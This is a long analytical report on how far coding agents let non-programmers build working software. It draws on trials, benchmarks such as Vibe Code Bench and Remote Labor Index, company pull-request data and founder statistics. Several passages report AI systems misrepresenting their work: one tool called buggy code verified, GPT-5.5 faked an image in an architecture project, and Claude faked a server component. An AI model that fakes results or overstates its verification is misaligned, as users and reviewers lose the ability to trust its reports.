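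Students who did better on the computing questions tended to build better applications. The correlation was 0.39, so computing scores alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in results. After adjusting for a test of general reasoning, the correlation fell to 0.28. Writing skill also correlated with better applications (0.29), but this fell to 0.19 after the same adjustment and was no longer statistically significant. The reasoning test was not very reliable, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of general ability.

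The students could not see the code, so reading it cannot explain why the stronger ones did better. Heavier AI use doesn't explain it either, since frequent users did slightly worse on the tasks. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computing education may help people break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary to describe what they want. Every participant had taken an introductory computing course, so the study probably understates the gap between programmers and people who have never coded.

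Balepur and colleagues got a different result. They randomly assigned 54 computing students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an early-2025 model. Students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference with the agent, and nearly everyone who used it did well.

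The studies' results probably differ because they presented the task differently. Balepur and colleagues gave students a written list of requirements, which they could paste straight into the agent. Thorgeirsson and colleagues withheld this kind of text, so students had to work out and describe the behaviour themselves. The results suggest that an agent can remove much of the advantage of programming skill when somebody has already specified a small program, but that some of the advantage remains when the user has to specify it.

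In the tic-tac-toe study, students who had used the agent understood their own code much less well afterwards, and among them the better programmers understood it best. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and that was because they started from more complete games. Prior knowledge did not clearly predict how well the agent users did on this task, so even the better programmers may struggle with code they hardly looked at when it was written.

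A person with an agent may do better than an agent alone. In a pilot reported in *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 junior students working with an agent made better websites than agents did by themselves on the same task. The comparison can't show whether the students contributed programming skill or just looked at the page and asked for changes.

Evidence on people who already program is mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested participants on OAuth, a standard that lets one service access a user's account on another. With GitHub Copilot, 20 of 22 produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and average completion time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Programming experience was still associated with success. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) also found that more experienced people got more tasks right and seemed to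 gain more from using an agent.

Other data suggest that less experienced programmers gain at least as much from AI as experienced ones. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers. Engineering Enablement reports that junior engineers who use AI daily save 4.9 hours a week, compared with 4.8 for the most senior ones, who had saved more than any other group three months earlier. That six-minute difference is too small to mean much. Junior engineers can already program, so none of these results shows what happens when someone has no coding skill.

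### Code that other people have to maintain

A working program can still be a poor one if nobody else can change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new developers to extend the resulting code without AI.

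The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality, whichever kind of code they inherited. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and the estimated speedup for habitual AI users was 55.9%. Both figures are observational. Habitual users' code may also have been slightly easier to maintain, according to a quality score from CodeScene, which employs Borg.

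*The Amplifier and the Evangelist* takes this last result as evidence that AI amplifies existing competence. But the result concerned how much people used AI, not how well they could program. The study also dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and nearly everyone in it could read and correct what the AI wrote.

Its design would suit a test of autonomy very well. Non-programmers and programmers could each build the same application with a current agent, and other developers could then try to extend each one without knowing who had made it. If the non-programmers' code took much longer to extend, that would reveal a problem that testing the finished application would miss. A second version of the study could let the later developers use agents too, since an agent may handle messy code better than a person does.

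### What happens when people choose their own tasks

Anthropic's Claude Code records cover far more people than any trial. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29% of the time. A session counted as a verified success if a classifier labeled it successful and detected solid evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or an explicit statement from the user. Each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the software group. Both groups improved over seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed about the same.

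Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant. The small gap does support that conclusion for the people in the data, but several things could have made it smaller or larger than a same-task comparison would:

- A lawyer or salesperson who chooses to use Claude Code is probably more technical than most of their colleagues.
- People pick their own tasks, and those outside software may pick easier ones.
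- Programmers routinely run tests and make commits, which makes their successes easier to verify. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the two groups scored 89% and 88%.
- Managers had the highest verified success rate of all, slightly above software workers, and some of them may be former programmers.

Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference than occupation. People the classifier rated as novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. These figures compare sessions of similar type and value. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. So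 a session that goes badly could make the user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Complete novices

Few studies involve people with no programming background. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people with and without programming experience explained data transformations to an AI in plain language. The programmers had only a modest advantage, and how people communicated, such as by giving plenty of examples, mattered more than programming experience. But the tasks were small and self-contained, much simpler than building an application.

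*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a complete application made by a non-programmer. One of its authors, who teaches children aged 6 to 11, wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got the bugs fixed, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed. She had already completed an online course in Google's AI tools and made more than 20 other things with them, so she is more like the marketer with a year's practice than a complete beginner.

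In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), researchers put a moderately complex app from the same tool through repeated rounds of testing and correction. The tool made design and coding errors, even though its replies described the code as verified every time. The researchers eventually got an app they considered free of bugs, and they argue that non-developers could do the same. However, they present their testing method in pseudocode, which a novice might find hard to follow.

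Both papers show that a patient non-programmer can build a useful app with a tool that makes mistakes. Neither has a comparison group, so they can't show how often other novices would succeed or how much faster a programmer would have been.

### Tests with no human helper

Another approach is to test what AI delivers on its own. This gives a rough idea of what non-programmers could expect if they described their needs clearly and accepted whatever came back. In practice they might do better, because they can try the software and ask for changes, or worse, because real requests are often vaguer than test instructions.

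*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, tests how well models build complete web applications from 100 specifications written from a non-technical point of view. The applications include a habit tracker, a service for finding parking and a tool for approving purchases. A model has up to five hours to build each one. An AI agent then runs a fixed series of tests on the finished application in a web browser, such as creating an account, posting a message and signing out. A test counts as passed if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests on average.

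Scores have risen since the original paper. In October 2026, Malo and colleagues reported 86% to 92% for nine recent models on version 1.1. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, at about $22 per application. The versions are not comparable, so the lower top score doesn't mean that models got worse, and the exact improvement is uncertain.

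These percentages are averages across tests, so a model can score high even when some of its applications have a broken feature. If a model passes 83.5% of tests and its failures are random, an application with ten tests would pass all of them only about 17% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder applications, which would make the real share of fully correct ones higher. ViBench measures the share of fully correct results directly. Its best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, got 46% and 42% fully correct on the first try, but newer models would probably do better.

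Some programming skill also went into setting up Vibe Code Bench. GPT-5 drafted the specifications, and product managers edited them until they stated or clearly implied every feature the tests would check. The researchers told the models which programming tools to use and provided them with services for databases, payments and email. A dentist who wants a booking site would have to arrange these things or use a product that does.

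The choice of AI judge also affects the results. Tran and colleagues compared several judges and found that pairs of them agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of individual steps. ViBench reports 99% agreement between its automated judge and human experts, so automated judging can work well when the steps are clear.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had completed in a median time of 11.5 hours. AI agents receive the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

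| Published | Best system | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic's announcement of the model |

Progress has been very fast, but not all of it comes from the models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

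The center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed far too many projects by new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Software can also look right on screen while having the same kind of hidden problem.

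Only a small part of the index is software. Three of its 23 categories clearly involve building it: web development, game development, and web and mobile design. A few others, such as data analysis, can involve some code. Mazeika and colleagues left out desktop applications, mobile development and software testing, as well as work that is hard to assess in a web browser, such as the server code behind a website. Game development is among the seven largest categories, but most of the large ones are fields such as video, graphic design and architecture. A rise in the overall rate could therefore come mostly from AI getting better at making videos or 3D models.

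The index can also understate how well AI writes software. In the original tests, some web games failed because their graphics were not up to professional standards, even though their code worked properly. A client who wanted a polished game would have been right to reject them.

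## Code from employees who are not programmers

Company records show what people without programming skill contribute at work, including to software that customers depend on, while trials and benchmarks test what they could build under set conditions. Most of these records classify people by job title, so they describe non-engineers (people who work outside engineering), some of whom may know how to program.

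Companies can measure participation, which is the share of non-engineers who open at least one pull request in a given period. They can also measure output share, the fraction of all merged changes that come from non-engineers. Other measures are the size of those changes and how many survive, meaning that nobody has reversed or rewritten them some months later.

The share of non-engineers who merge code can grow much faster than their share of all merged changes. For example, a company might have 100 engineers, who merge 1,000 changes a month, and 100 other employees, of whom 3 merge one change each. A year later, the engineers have coding agents and merge 2,500 changes a month, and 10 of the other employees merge one each. Participation among non-engineers has more than tripled, but their share of merged changes has only risen from 0.3% to 0.4%. If their ten changes all correct spelling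 mistakes, or engineers rewrite them within a month, non-engineers have added almost nothing that lasts.

According to *Kapwing Got Every Employee Shipping Code*, all of the roughly 25 employees at Kapwing, a video-editing startup, had committed code by 23 March 2026, 12 of them engineers. That share can't rise any further, however much AI improves. The company also counted nearly 108 pull requests tagged with OpenAI's Codex that quarter, but that total doesn't separate the engineers' pull requests from everyone else's.

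The amount of work in a pull request also varies. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* uses data from the second quarter of 2026. If pull requests keep growing, the same number of them could contain much more code.

### Linear's figures by job

The best data on participation come from *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026), a report by the project-tracking company Linear. It gives the share of Linear's users in each kind of job who attached a pull request within 30 days. The last two columns divide each group's share by the engineers' share.

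| Job | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Ratio to engineers, 2024 | Ratio to engineers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20% | 22% | 34% | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 3% | 3% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Design | 1% | 2% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Sales, marketing and similar | 1% | 1% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Nearly all the growth came in the second year, when coding agents became dependable. Founders, whom Linear lists separately, also became much more active.

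The data cover only paying customers and the code repositories they have connected to Linear. Linear inferred people's roles from their job titles and counted pull requests when they were opened, whether or not they were later merged. It calls the figures floors because it can't see code that people ship elsewhere. Only about a third of engineers attached a pull request in June 2026, even though opening them is a routine part of an engineer's job, which suggests that Linear misses a lot.

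Part of the rise among product managers reflects changes that also affected engineers. Better agents help both groups, and customers may have connected more of their code to Linear over the two years. If the product managers' share had grown in proportion to the engineers' share, it would have gone from 3% to about 5%. It went to 10%, so about two of the seven percentage points match the general rise and five are specific to product managers.

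In percentage points, however, engineers gained more than product managers (14 versus 7), so the gap between them widened. The ratio is probably the better measure, because a change in how much code Linear can detect would tend to multiply every group's share by a similar factor. Rounding can't explain the increase in the ratio for product managers or designers, but it could explain most of the increase for sales and marketing.

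Linear does not break down pull requests by job, so its data can't show non-engineers' share of output. Pull requests per customer rose 111% in two years, so non-engineers would have had to open far more of them just to keep the same share. Teams that had connected a coding agent went from 21 pull requests a week to 65, while other teams went from 8 to 10. The teams with agents were already more productive in 2024, so the agents may not have caused all of the difference.

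### epilot, Ramp and Intercom

epilot, a European company that makes software for energy suppliers, has published unusually complete numbers. In February 2026 it gave product managers, designers and support staff access to its 219 code repositories, along with coding agents. Kuosmanen, in *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*, reports that the company merged 629 pull requests over 60 days, of which 40 came from 11 non-engineers. That is an output share of 6.4%.

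The title slightly overstates this. More than 50 non-engineers had agents, so at most about one in five got a change merged, and one product manager wrote 13 of the 40 merged changes. epilot's 40 or so engineers merged nearly 15 changes each, compared with fewer than 4 for each non-engineer who contributed. Merged changes are a better denominator than deployments, since one change can lead to several deployments. The company deploys software more than 150 times a week, and 40 changes would be only about 3% of those deployments.

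Some of the 40 were real features. A product manager built automatic tagging for uploaded files, which he had specified three months earlier but no one had built. A colleague in sales or marketing added pivot tables that customers now use. Without agents, both features would probably have waited for an engineer.

Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, reports a larger share. In the post *How to get your company AI pilled* (2026), its product chief, Geoff Charles, writes that non-engineers account for 12% of "human-initiated" pull requests on its production code, or thousands a month. He doesn't say how many merged. If non-engineers opened even 2,000 a month, the total would be more than 16,000, or about ten for each of Ramp's 1,600 employees. At that rate, many of the changes are probably very small or never merge.

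Ramp's figure also covers only "human-initiated" work. Automations now start more of the company's agent sessions than people do, according to the introduction to Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp's technical staff. If the automated sessions led to as many pull requests as people's sessions, non-engineers would account for about 6% of all pull requests, close to epilot's figure.

Two other statistics from Ramp could be mistaken for non-engineers' share of output. Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* describes Inspect, Ramp's in-house agent, which writes 75% of the pull requests the company merges. Engineers use Inspect too, so this figure includes their work as well as that of non-engineers. gu-log's *Ramp's PMs Are Sending Their Own PRs Now* (2026) relays a post by Ramp's head of data, who said in February that 80% of product managers, 70% of compliance staff and 55% of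 finance staff had adopted Claude Code. Many of them may use it only to analyse data.

At Intercom, which makes customer-support software, much of what non-engineers build never becomes a pull request. Intercom gave Claude Code to its whole staff, and within a month more than 300 people were using it every week. In one week they published 330 pages, mostly interactive reports and small apps, to an internal catalogue. A marketing executive published a calendar of more than 270 events the day after first trying the tool.

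Intercom's *2×* reports that merged pull requests per person in research and development doubled in nine months. The company counts everyone in that department, including designers and managers, so the figure can't show who wrote the extra code. Lenny's Newsletter mentions that Intercom's designers and product managers now ship code, but doesn't give their share of the total.

The internal apps may be better evidence of autonomy than the pull requests. An Intercom employee can publish a page by asking Claude to share it, without waiting for an engineer to approve the code. Ramp reports similar activity, with over 800 people making more than 1,500 apps in six weeks. Counting only pull requests leaves out the software that programmers touched least. But these apps are less demanding than a product with thousands of customers, and some are hardly used. Intercom's catalogue had about 2,500 views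 in a week, fewer than eight per page published in a week. Neither company reports how many of the apps still work months later.

Even companies that sell these tools distinguish between building new apps and changing existing products. In *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, written for Replit in October, McLachlan (2026) said that almost anyone can build an app, but that people outside engineering still can't change a company's core product. McLachlan's reasons were that they can't show that a change works, engineers have no time to teach them how the team writes code, and getting the product to run for testing is a project in itself. Replit was promoting a remedy, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but Linear's figures fit the description, since even in 2026 nine in ten product managers attached no pull request in a month.

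### Review and repair by engineers

At epilot, a non-engineer describes a change, Claude writes it, and an engineer reviews and merges it. A few weeks into the experiment, a non-engineer deployed code to customers without review. The code did no damage, but the company then tightened the rule. Counting merged changes doesn't distinguish those an engineer approved at a glance from those an engineer half rewrote.

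*When non-devs open PRs*, a newsletter issue by Zaides that Linear sponsored, gives an engineering manager's view of this work. A designer on the team opened a pull request of about 10,000 lines that mixed small changes to wording and styling with a large new feature that needed work on the server. Claude had faked the server's part, and the designer didn't realise that this was a problem. In Linear's data, a pull request like this would count as much as a finished feature.

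Zaides first asked for volunteers to review pull requests from non-engineers, but most of the requests were forgotten. Now each non-engineer is paired with an engineer. Zaides approved one change that broke something, then noticed the fault through monitoring and fixed it. The non-engineers tend to get the credit, while nobody mentions the engineers who taught them and who reviewed and repaired their work.

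Engineers can also help before a review begins, so a review log can make an employee's work look more independent than it was. Pyn's *The first PRs shipped by Customer Success* describes two changes that the company's head of customer success wrote with Claude Code. Engineers approved both without asking for corrections, but they had already reorganised the code to suit AI, refined the prompts that staff wrote, and worked through earlier changes with her from start to finish.

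A useful record would include the first version of each non-programmer's change, everything programmers altered before and after it merged, and the time programmers spent on it. GitLab's *Non-Linear Productivity* proposes tracking the "cost per accepted change", which includes setup, review and later repairs as well as writing the code. If GitLab or another company published that cost separately for programmers and non-programmers, and showed how much of it was engineers' time, it would be much clearer how much hidden help non-programmers receive.

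A company could also run an experiment to measure how much engineers' corrections matter. Engineers would review non-programmers' low-risk changes as usual and note any corrections needed, but for a random half of the changes they would withhold their comments unless they saw a danger to customers. The company would then compare later faults in the two halves.

### How much agent code goes unreviewed

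Some projects already merge agent-written code without human review. Amplifying, a research site, samples merged pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub. It limits its review figures to projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), so that personal experiments don't dominate.

| Period in 2026 | Pull requests sampled | No human reviewer |
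|---|---|---|
| 7 May to 5 June | 230 | 44.3% |
| 16 July to 14 August | 268 | 54.5% |
| 30 July to 28 August | 268 | 56% |

The first row comes from an earlier reading by Amplifying, the second from its *Autonomy*, and the third from its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The last report's headline is that most merged agent work "still passes a human", but its figures put the share at only 44%.

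With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. The rise since May is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the mix of agents and projects may also have changed, and review rates differ greatly between agents. In the July and August sample, people reviewed 79.5% of merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 44.4% of those from Claude Code and 32% of those from Codex.

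Amplifying's *Coding Agents* defines a reviewer as a human other than the author. Code therefore counts as unreviewed even if a programmer directed the agent, read every line and merged the result. Many of the people directing agents on public GitHub are probably programmers, so the lack of review doesn't show that AI wrote more than half of this code without expert help. When a non-programmer makes a change, however, the reviewer may be the first person who can read the code.

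Agents now account for a large part of public code, though estimates vary. Amplifying's *Languages* found signs of an agent in 30.1% of pull requests across 32 programming languages in October 2026, up from 19.4% in an earlier reading. Some of these counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs, so the increase may not all be real. In a direct sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, the share was only 17.8%. Greptile, which sells AI code review, reports 27.6% for April 2026 across 65,000 organisations in *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's*. These figures don't measure whether the person asking for the code could program.

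Data from Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools for building them, give a better idea of what review contributes. The company uses an AI model to sort changes by risk and lets the low-risk ones merge without human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* compares low-risk changes with and without human review. Vercel later reversed none of the 671 that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. Reversals were so rare that the difference could easily be chance. Before the experiment, people approved more than half of all changes without commenting.

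Intercom's AI system approved 19.2% of merged pull requests without human review, and 86% of those were 20 lines or shorter.

These results suggest that engineers' formal approval of a small change often adds little, so an engineer's approval of a non-programmer's change is weak evidence that the change needed an engineer. But neither company reports results by the author's job, and Vercel's changes may have been safe because engineers directed the agents and checked the code before submitting it. The reversal rate for unreviewed changes by people who can't program would settle whether such changes need an engineer.

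Review rates will also become harder to interpret, because human review will fall for programmers and non-programmers alike as companies adopt agents that review pull requests. Anthropic launched a set of these agents in November because teams can now generate code far faster than they can check it, according to Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026). In June, Shopify still required a person to review production code, though its head of engineering expected that to change, according to Bessemer's *Inside AI-pilled engineering teams* (2026).

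### Permissions and management pressure

A change in access rules could raise epilot's count from zero to 40 even if the AI stayed the same. A company that doesn't give non-engineers access to its code will record no contributions from them, however capable the agents are.

Managers can also raise participation by demanding it. Kapwing's chief executive set a target of 100% participation and gave each employee a small, clearly defined task before the training session. DX's *Doubling productivity of your engineering team using AI* reports that Intercom made effective use of AI part of its performance expectations for designers and product managers. Charles writes that Ramp mandated and tracked AI use, created leaderboards and added AI proficiency to its hiring screens. He says employees who only sometimes use ChatGPT and don't start improving on their own "will most likely not be at the company".

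People under that kind of pressure have good reason to submit something, whether or not it is useful. This mostly distorts the trend and the number of participants. Pressure is a weaker explanation for a substantial feature that customers use, because it can't make an agent write working code for someone who couldn't otherwise get it.

To separate these causes, a company would need to record when each employee received access and when managers introduced targets. It could then follow people whose access and targets stayed the same while a new model arrived. If their merged output jumped, the model would be a likely cause. Giving teams access in random order, a few months apart, would show the effect of access. Linear's figures can't be used to separate the two effects, because companies widened access to their code in the same year that agents improved.

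### Changes to wording and styling

Many of the changes that non-engineers make are small. Andrew Filev, the founder of the coding-tool company Zencoder, wrote a guest article for VentureBeat about becoming a company "where everyone ships". His two main examples are a small game to play while an agent works and a correction to the layout of some plugins. At epilot, native speakers made 116 improvements to the German translation with almost no help from engineers, which was useful work but mostly required knowing German.

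For now, Zaides would limit non-engineers to editing wording, making visual changes that don't affect how the program behaves, and editing the prompts for AI features. If many companies adopt that rule, non-engineers could produce a rapidly growing number of pull requests without touching the parts of a program where programming skill matters most.

Counting lines of code doesn't show how difficult the work was. The designer's 10,000 lines included a feature with no working server behind it, while a correct one-line change to a payment rule can require a good understanding of the whole system. Companies should instead record what each change affects, such as text, appearance, the program's logic, stored data or security. Vercel's risk labels are a simple version of this. A company could also apply the same labels to older changes to find out whether non-engineers are moving into harder work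 or only doing more easy work.

The records should also cover what happens to changes after they merge. epilot, Ramp and Intercom do not report how much of their non-engineers' code remains in use. A company could report how many of those changes were still in use after six months and who had maintained them, with the same information for similar changes by engineers.

### Tools that engineers built first

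The agents that non-engineers use at these companies are customized. Engineers at epilot built a ready-made workspace with copies of all 219 repositories, a live preview of every proposed change, and an index of the company's coding conventions and past technical decisions. They also added the company's standard buttons, colours and spacing to the agent's instructions. Kuosmanen says agents without this kind of context "produce garbage".

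Ramp has invested more in its coding agent, Inspect. *Inside Ramp's software factory*, a profile by Port, which sells tools to engineering teams, says that about five people are responsible for Inspect and more than 150 engineers have contributed to its code. Inspect runs each session in a disposable copy of Ramp's systems, where the agent can test its own work. Designers can also do most of a task and hand the session to an engineer to finish.

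All of this is skilled programming work done before the non-programmer starts. How much it counts against autonomy depends on whether it is done once or repeatedly. If engineers spend 400 hours on such tools and the tools are used for 40 changes, each change takes 10 hours of expert work, more than many of them would have taken by hand. Over 4,000 changes, it is 6 minutes each. Programmers also built the phone networks and databases that every application relies on, but nobody would count those hours when a dentist makes a booking page.

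Companies could therefore log the hours engineers spend building and maintaining these tools, and divide them by the number of changes that non-programmers merge. If that figure fell towards zero while the changes stayed equally difficult, non-programmers would be depending less on engineers. A more direct test would give the same people and agent similar tasks in two codebases, one with the tools and one without.

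### Unusually technical volunteers

Some of the non-engineers who contribute most have relevant experience. At Kapwing, the manager of quality assurance (testing software for faults) ranked among the top five employees by number of pull requests. Someone in that job may never have written the product's code but knows a lot about how software fails. At epilot, one product manager made a third of the non-engineers' changes.

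Zaides describes two product managers who read the reviewers' comments, improved over time and produced decent front-end and back-end code. Both then concluded that this was a poor use of their time, because their pull requests still drew many comments and they had other work to do. A low count of contributions from non-programmers can therefore reflect their priorities as well as their abilities, and the people best able to contribute may also have the most valuable other work to do.

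Kapwing's target removed self-selection among its employees, because everyone had to take part. But people who join a 25-person software startup are probably more comfortable with technology than most office workers, and committing one prepared change doesn't show that someone could keep contributing code.

epilot would have to give a short coding test to only 11 people to find out how many of its 40 changes came from someone who could have written them by hand.

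## The coding experience of founders at small firms

The non-engineers at Ramp and epilot used tools that engineers had built, and epilot's engineers reviewed the non-engineers' code. That kind of help is much harder to overlook in a firm of one to five people. If nobody in such a firm has ever coded, its software probably came from AI or from some other tool made for non-programmers. A rise in the number of these firms with working software would suggest that AI autonomy is growing.

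A small firm's product is also a harder test of AI than an internal app, because customers pay for it and expect it to keep working, and the founder has no engineering department to call when it breaks.

### Which firms, which founders and when

The measure is the share of small software firms in which no founder could program before starting the firm. A firm counts as small if it starts with five or fewer people, including founders. Firms that later grow past five should still count, because excluding them would remove many of the most successful ones. A firm counts as a software firm if its customers pay mainly for software or for something the software does.

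A founder has coding experience if they have held a programming job, earned a computing degree or written a substantial program without AI. Researchers need to check every founder, since one programmer among three founders can write all the code. They should also count only experience from before the firm began, so that a founder who later learns to code from an agent still counts as inexperienced.

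The share of founders who can code can differ a great deal depending on when researchers measure it. Founding a firm takes little more than a form and a fee. A first paying customer is better evidence that the product works, and surviving a year is also evidence that the founder can keep it working. Stripe (2025), whose Atlas service incorporates companies, reports that 20% of the startups it incorporated in 2025 charged a customer within 30 days, up from 8% in 2020, but it doesn't say how many of those founders could code.

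The New York Times' *A.I. Provides Launchpad For All Kinds Of Start-Ups* features Steven Bright, who used ChatGPT to start a company called Skittenz. It makes colourful coverings for mittens, according to the version of the story in West Hawaii Today, *AI is helping to launch new businesses (and not just AI businesses)* (2024). Skittenz doesn't count under the definition, whatever Bright's coding experience, because its customers are buying mitten covers.

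*Non-technical Founders Are Building Prototypes and Apps Now* (Head, 2025) describes another founder, who said she was "not tech savvy" until she built a working prototype of a customer-management app for the industry she serves. She probably counts as a non-programmer, but she also has a technical team, and its slow work and mistakes frustrate her. Her prototype is evidence that AI can build software without a programmer, though her product still depends on the team.

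Head adds that other founders now ship apps to paying customers and fix the bugs themselves, or with much less engineering help than a year earlier. These founders would be better examples, but Head doesn't name them and calls them "more technical" than the first founder, so some may be able to program.

### The rise of solo founders

Most of the available data count founders without recording whether they can code. In *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, Carey (2026) reports on companies incorporated through Stripe Atlas. According to Collison (2025), in *Atlas Year*, Atlas incorporated more than 23,000 companies in 2025 and accounted for over a fifth of new Delaware C corporations, the usual legal form for American startups. Carta, which manages ownership records for startups, gives figures in its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026). CTech reports a count by altshare, which publishes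 data on startup equity. Chepenko, writing for the data vendor Extruct, counted the solo founders in two batches of startups funded by Y Combinator, in *YC W26 Batch Breakdown* and *YC X26 Batch Breakdown*.

| Group of startups | Solo founders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporated through Stripe Atlas, second quarter of 2026 | 63% | Carey |
| Founded on Carta, 2025 | about 36% | Carta |
| New startups in altshare's report, second quarter of 2026 | nearly 25% | CTech |
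| Y Combinator, spring 2026 | 13% | Chepenko |
| Y Combinator, winter 2026 | 11% | Chepenko |

Solo founding is growing. The share of companies with a solo founder was 23.7% in 2019 in Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), and altshare's figure has almost doubled in four years. The sources report different levels partly because Stripe counts companies when they incorporate, while Carta counts them once they start raising money, according to Solo Founders' *Solo founder raises $50M from Kleiner Perkins and Founders Fund* (2026). Y Combinator's figures also depend on whom it chooses to fund.

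A solo founder may well be a programmer. AI could let someone who can't code do without a technical partner, but it could also let a programmer do without a partner who handles marketing, contracts and customers. Both changes would raise the share of solo founders, but only the first would be evidence that AI can build software on its own. The founders who became more active in Linear's pull-request data may have been programmers already.

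Business registrations are even less informative. CBS News, citing Census Bureau data, reports that new business formation in the US is at a record high, and TechRound reports 580,612 new businesses in March 2026, up 14% in a year. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) explains that the Census series is based on applications for a tax number. The bureau publishes the series only by broad industry. It can't separate a two-person app company from a large software firm's new subsidiary, and it has no data on founders' skills.

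### What founders did before

No public source appears to track founders' coding experience year by year. The closest is *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025), which covers 59,642 first launches from 2020 to mid-2025 on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new digital products. Cao and Bhatia matched each product's lead founder to a LinkedIn career history and found that only 28% had come straight from a computing job.

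Many of the other 72% may still have been able to code, like the managers who used to be engineers. 28% of the lead founders were 25 or younger, and people that young may have coded for years without holding a programming job. Cao and Bhatia looked only at the lead founder, so a co-founder may have written the code.

Their main comparison is more useful. They sorted products into categories with high and low use of AI, based on how many launches ran on app-building platforms, and compared launches in each before and after AI coding tools became widely available in mid-2022. They estimate that launches rose 42% more in the high-use categories. The effect was about the same whether or not the lead founder came from a computing job, and almost identical for founders with and without a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If launches by programmers and non-programmers grow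 by the same proportion, the non-programmers' share doesn't change.

Managerial experience made a much bigger difference than coding experience. The estimated effect was about twice as large for founders who had not come from a management job as for those who had. This fits the idea that AI has been replacing a partner with business skills at least as much as one with technical skills.

Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, studied a 2% sample of American LinkedIn users, about 950,000 people. The share with a founder's job title rose from roughly 7.3% in the late 2010s to 7.8% in early 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, people founded their first firm at about 2.4 times the earlier rate, whether or not they had worked in research, engineering or development.

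Yan and Zhou then compared people from industries that use AI heavily with people from industries that don't. Only people with technical experience showed an extra rise in founding that Yan and Zhou could link to AI. The study's keywords for founders include "owner", so it covers businesses of every kind, and its technical group includes civil engineers as well as programmers. Even so, Yan and Zhou agree with Cao and Bhatia that AI had not shifted founding towards people without technical backgrounds.

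Bena and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction when they linked American startups founded from 2020 to 2024 to their founders' LinkedIn profiles. In industries more exposed to AI, founders increasingly came from occupations where people use AI heavily, such as programming, and their profiles emphasized technical skills more and fundraising less. However, the researchers could match founders for only about a third of the startups.

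A much larger study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used more than 12 million Chinese company registrations. It found that, in areas with a history of AI patents, new firms became smaller and more of them came from first-time founders. The study counts founders as first-time if they had not recently started another company. That group could include veteran programmers, so the finding doesn't show how much coding experience the founders had.

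All of these data end by mid-2025, before many programmers considered coding agents dependable. Lovable, which builds an app from a written description, launched publicly only in November 2024. Cao and Bhatia wanted independent ventures, so they removed apps that still ran on an AI coding platform's own web address, which probably excluded many products made by non-programmers. The studies provide good evidence that early AI tools helped programmers start firms at least as much as they helped non-programmers, but little evidence about 2026.

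### More entrants with the same chance of survival

Suppose researchers did have the right data and found that non-programmers ran a growing share of surviving software firms. The rise could come entirely from more of them trying. Imagine that programmers found 90 firms a year and half survive, while non-programmers found 10 and a tenth survive. Then AI tools become fashionable, and 110 non-programmers start firms instead of 10:

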